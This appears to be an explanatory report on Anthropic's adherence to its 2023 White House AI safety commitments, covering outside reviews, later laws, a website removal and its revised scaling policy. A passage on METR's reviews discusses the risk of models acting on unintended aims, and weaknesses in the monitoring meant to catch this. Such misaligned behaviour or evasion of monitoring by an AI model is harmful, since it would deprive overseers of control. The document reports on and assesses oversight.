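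Judging by the replies that did arrive, one from Anthropic might not have settled much. Schrantz described Amazon's red-teaming, partnerships and watermarks in general terms. On information sharing, Google mostly listed projects it had joined and pledges it had signed, and gave no example of a risk it had reported to a government. It did mention that Anthropic was a founding member of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry security group launched in July 2024. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center brief that followed, is about the Munich accord, so it doesn't supply the missing information.

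### What non-public evidence can reveal

Apart from the occasional leak, all these checks depended on what companies chose to publish or to tell people who asked. In 2026 the evaluation group METR saw more when it reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August document whose public version has redactions. METR did not assess the White House commitments, but its reviews show how different a company's safety work can look to someone who has read unpublished material.

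*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting on aims that its developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

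A scorer using Wang's method could not have noticed this. The public report would earn Anthropic the same point for reporting its safety evaluations whether the monitoring behind it was strong or weak. The hidden evidence counted against Anthropic in this case, but elsewhere it could count in Anthropic's favor, for instance by showing that very few employees can access the model weights.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

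METR had much wider access for its next review, including extensive non-public data beyond the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this danger. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, though METR kept the right to disclose whether anything was redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. An outside check on the promises about model weights and insider threats would need access on similar terms, because most of the evidence is in access logs and personnel procedures that no company is likely to publish.

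## The pledge after the change of administration in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to the White House. Biden had issued the order three months after the companies made their pledge. It instructed them to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which effectively ended the testing requirements.

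The White House commitments survived these changes because they were the companies' own promises and didn't depend on the order. The order hadn't replaced them either. Apple signed the pledge nine months after Biden issued the order, which would have been pointless if his administration thought the pledge had already ended. But the new administration had no obvious reason to check whether companies were keeping promises they had made to Biden.

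### The missing entry

By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, pointed this out in a series of posts on X. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the group said the deleted material included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Commitments on image-based sexual abuse remained on the site.

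Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the thread, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion". He said the company was working on a fix and added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments". People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional. Clark didn't explicitly say so in the words it quotes, and he didn't explain who had removed the entry or why.

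Anthropic later restored the entry, and the version of the page dated August 28, 2025 lists the pledge fourth of eight. When Anthropic restored it is less clear. The copy with the unreliable date of November 19, 2024 also includes the pledge, but under the title "Transparency Hub", a name Anthropic announced on February 27, 2025. That copy therefore probably dates either from the few days before the Midas Project noticed the gap or from after Anthropic fixed it.

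It is unclear whether Anthropic still lists the pledge. The July 2026 version of the page still has the heading "List of Voluntary Commitments", but the page's text contains no entries. Anthropic now tags some passages with two newer pledges, from the Trusted Tech Alliance and a summit in New Delhi, so it has probably revised the list since 2025.

### Retreat or editing error

The timing makes a deliberate retreat plausible. The entry disappeared without any announcement within weeks of Trump's orders, while Anthropic was sending the new White House its recommendations on AI policy. A company in that position might prefer not to advertise a promise it had made to Biden.

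But Anthropic left the image-abuse commitments in place, which also came from Biden's White House. Someone removing traces of the old administration would presumably have taken out both. The subjects that the Midas Project named also appear in the August 2025 version, where Anthropic still cites its membership of the Frontier Model Forum and its research on discriminatory outputs. Anthropic had renamed the page about a week before the missing entry was reported, and an item could easily drop off a list during such a change.

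Anthropic restored the entry while Trump was in office, which is also evidence against a lasting retreat from the pledge. The same August version cited Anthropic's work for the Trump White House's Pledge to America's Youth, an education initiative, so the company was apparently willing to publicize its promises to both administrations on one page.

An editing error therefore seems more likely. The restoration doesn't prove it, since a company that had quietly dropped the pledge might also put it back after a watchdog noticed. Anthropic's internal edit history could show which happened, but the company hasn't published it.

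The pledge didn't require companies to display it, so even a deliberate removal would not have released Anthropic from it. Clark's reply matters more than the missing entry because it is a direct public statement that Anthropic still considered itself bound under the new administration. This public renewal of the promise could also matter if the FTC ever tried to enforce the pledge.

### Whether later laws have replaced the pledge

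The pledge is meant to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. The two obvious candidates are California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, to publish a report with each new frontier model, and to notify the state of serious safety incidents. The law makes companies' own safety commitments legally binding (Fortune, 2026). Its scope is clearer than the pledge's because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But it covers a narrower range of risks, since it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

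The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. Separate rules cover the labelling of AI-made content.

| Commitment | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
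| Red-teaming | Partly: covers catastrophic risks but not bias | Mostly: requires adversarial testing of the most capable models |
| Information sharing | Partly: serious incidents go to the state | Partly: serious incidents go to regulators |
| Protection of model weights | Mostly: companies must publish security practices and follow them | Mostly: companies must secure the most capable models |
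| Outside reports of flaws | No | No |
| Labelling of AI-made content | No | Yes, including text |
| Public reporting | Partly: a public report, mainly on catastrophic risk | Partly: most of the documents go to regulators and business customers |
| Research on societal risks | No | No |
| Society's greatest challenges | No | No |

Neither law requires a company to pay people who find flaws, to study bias or child safety, or to work on cancer and climate change. A law may also require less than the pledge on a subject they both cover. Under the sixth commitment, for example, Anthropic must report on a model's effects on fairness and bias, which SB 53 does not require.

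Read literally, the pledge could be ended by a state or European law, but the context suggests that only federal law counts. The fact sheet in AGORA paired the pledge with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The White House text of September 2023 also describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". If only federal rules count, the pledge is still in force, because Congress has passed no comparable law.

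If state and European laws do count, the commitments appear to lapse together rather than one by one, because the clause sets a single end point for the whole group. Even combined, the two laws don't address three of the eight subjects, so it is hard to say that they cover "substantially the same issues".

Someone who thinks the commitments lapse separately could argue that EU law has already ended the fifth, on labelling, and perhaps the third, on model weights. But it would be odd for EU law to release Anthropic from a promise to the American government when that law doesn't protect an American who sees an unlabelled image in Ohio.

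There is another reason to doubt that SB 53 replaces even the commitments it overlaps with. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that lawmakers built such laws around voluntary frameworks, which gave the frameworks legal weight but left companies to write the standards and check their own compliance. On that view, the law mostly enforces what a company has chosen to promise. That still improves on the pledge, which nobody enforces. The Midas Project has already accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and Fortune could report this as a possible violation of state law.

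So the pledge probably still applies in full. Clark's statement doesn't show whether Anthropic agrees, because it came ten months before SB 53 took effect.

### The same promises as legal duties

Anthropic now has one document for what the law requires and another for what it does voluntarily. The legal one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons threats, harmful manipulation, and sabotage or loss of control by an AI system. It sets out tiers for judging how dangerous a model's abilities are, and explains how Anthropic reduces the risks, protects its model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic says it uses the framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which presumably include European ones, since harmful manipulation is a named risk in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models but not one of SB 53's catastrophic risks.

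The framework overlaps most with the first and third commitments, on red-teaming and model weights. Anthropic would still have to do much of this work if it stopped honoring the White House pledge. The RSP is still voluntary, and the company says the policy may go beyond or differ from what the law requires.

Anthropic had asked for a legal duty of this kind. In its 2025 response to a draft report from a working group set up by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, Anthropic pointed out that companies did not have to document their tests publicly, "and therefore not all companies do". It thought a light-touch rule could fix this without impeding innovation, and called the matter urgent because powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026. That July, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, it welcomed Trump's plan for AI policy but called transparency standards for AI development a crucial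 next step.

This argument is close to an admission that the voluntary approach had failed across the industry. Sixteen companies had promised in the sixth commitment to report on their safety tests, and by Anthropic's account some companies still weren't documenting theirs. The argument also suited Anthropic, the only signatory to get full marks from Wang and colleagues for public reporting, because a disclosure law would be less of a burden for it than for most of its rivals. The argument may still be right, but this advantage is a reason to expect Anthropic to prefer disclosure rules to rules that would stop it releasing a model.

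The federal government chose another voluntary agreement instead. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that on September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Trump called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that it has four points and focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* also describes it as voluntary.

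The accord is only morally binding, so it is not a regulation and can't end the 2023 pledge under the duration clause. Its audits, if they happen, could provide the outside checking that the pledge lacked. But the accord covers fewer companies. The six do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Inflection, which signed the pledge with Anthropic in July 2023. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as a path toward self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

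### Government testing and the dispute over Mythos

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration were cooperative in some areas and hostile in others. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei listed a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and deployments on classified networks. He was responding to David Sacks, the White House's lead AI adviser, who had attacked the company's calls for more regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025).

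By March 2026 the Department of War had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was challenging the designation in court. According to a legal analysis cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, this was a questionable use of a label meant for foreign adversaries, not for contract disputes. No other AI company had faced an equivalent sanction.

Safety testing continued throughout, including CAISI's partnership with Anthropic. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also submit new models for security tests before release. Days later, the announcement disappeared from the department's website for unclear reasons, and its link redirected to CAISI's site, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

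An Anthropic model called Mythos was a major reason for the administration's renewed interest in testing. It was good enough at finding ways to break into software that officials saw it as a national security risk. Platformer reports that Anthropic had given a preview to roughly 50 companies and wanted to extend access to 120, but the White House opposed the expansion. In the July 2026 version of its commitments page, Anthropic says it gave access to the launch partners in Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software.

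The White House commitments do little to resolve a dispute like this. Anthropic had promised to test its models for cyber risks and share information with governments, but not to give the government any say over who could use them. The first commitment, on red-teaming, covered only major public releases, and a preview for 50 companies arguably isn't one. The model that worried officials most may therefore have fallen outside that commitment, at least until a wider release.

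### The revised Responsible Scaling Policy

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a different voluntary promise, the commitment in its RSP to pause development or deployment if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The new RSP assesses safety in relative terms and has no strict red lines, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

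Engadget linked the change to the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic at the time. The timing fits, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the revision's main author, gives a different history. It says that its author had pushed for the change for about a year, that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and that Anthropic was to blame for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The revision also added a safety roadmap and the Risk Reports.

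Outside reactions were mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* supports the added transparency, which still rests largely on self-reporting, and favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep. GovAI's researchers worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* is harsher and treats the change as an admission that voluntary commitments don't work. It says "will not" would be more accurate than Anthropic's statement that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone.

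Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first in the index, with a C+.

The revision did not break the White House commitments, which never included a promise to pause or to withhold a model, but it is relevant evidence of how Anthropic treats voluntary promises. Anthropic gave up the pause commitment when it thought that keeping it would mean stopping while rivals continued. The White House commitments have not required a sacrifice on that scale, so Anthropic's continued support for them is weak evidence of whether it would keep them if they did.
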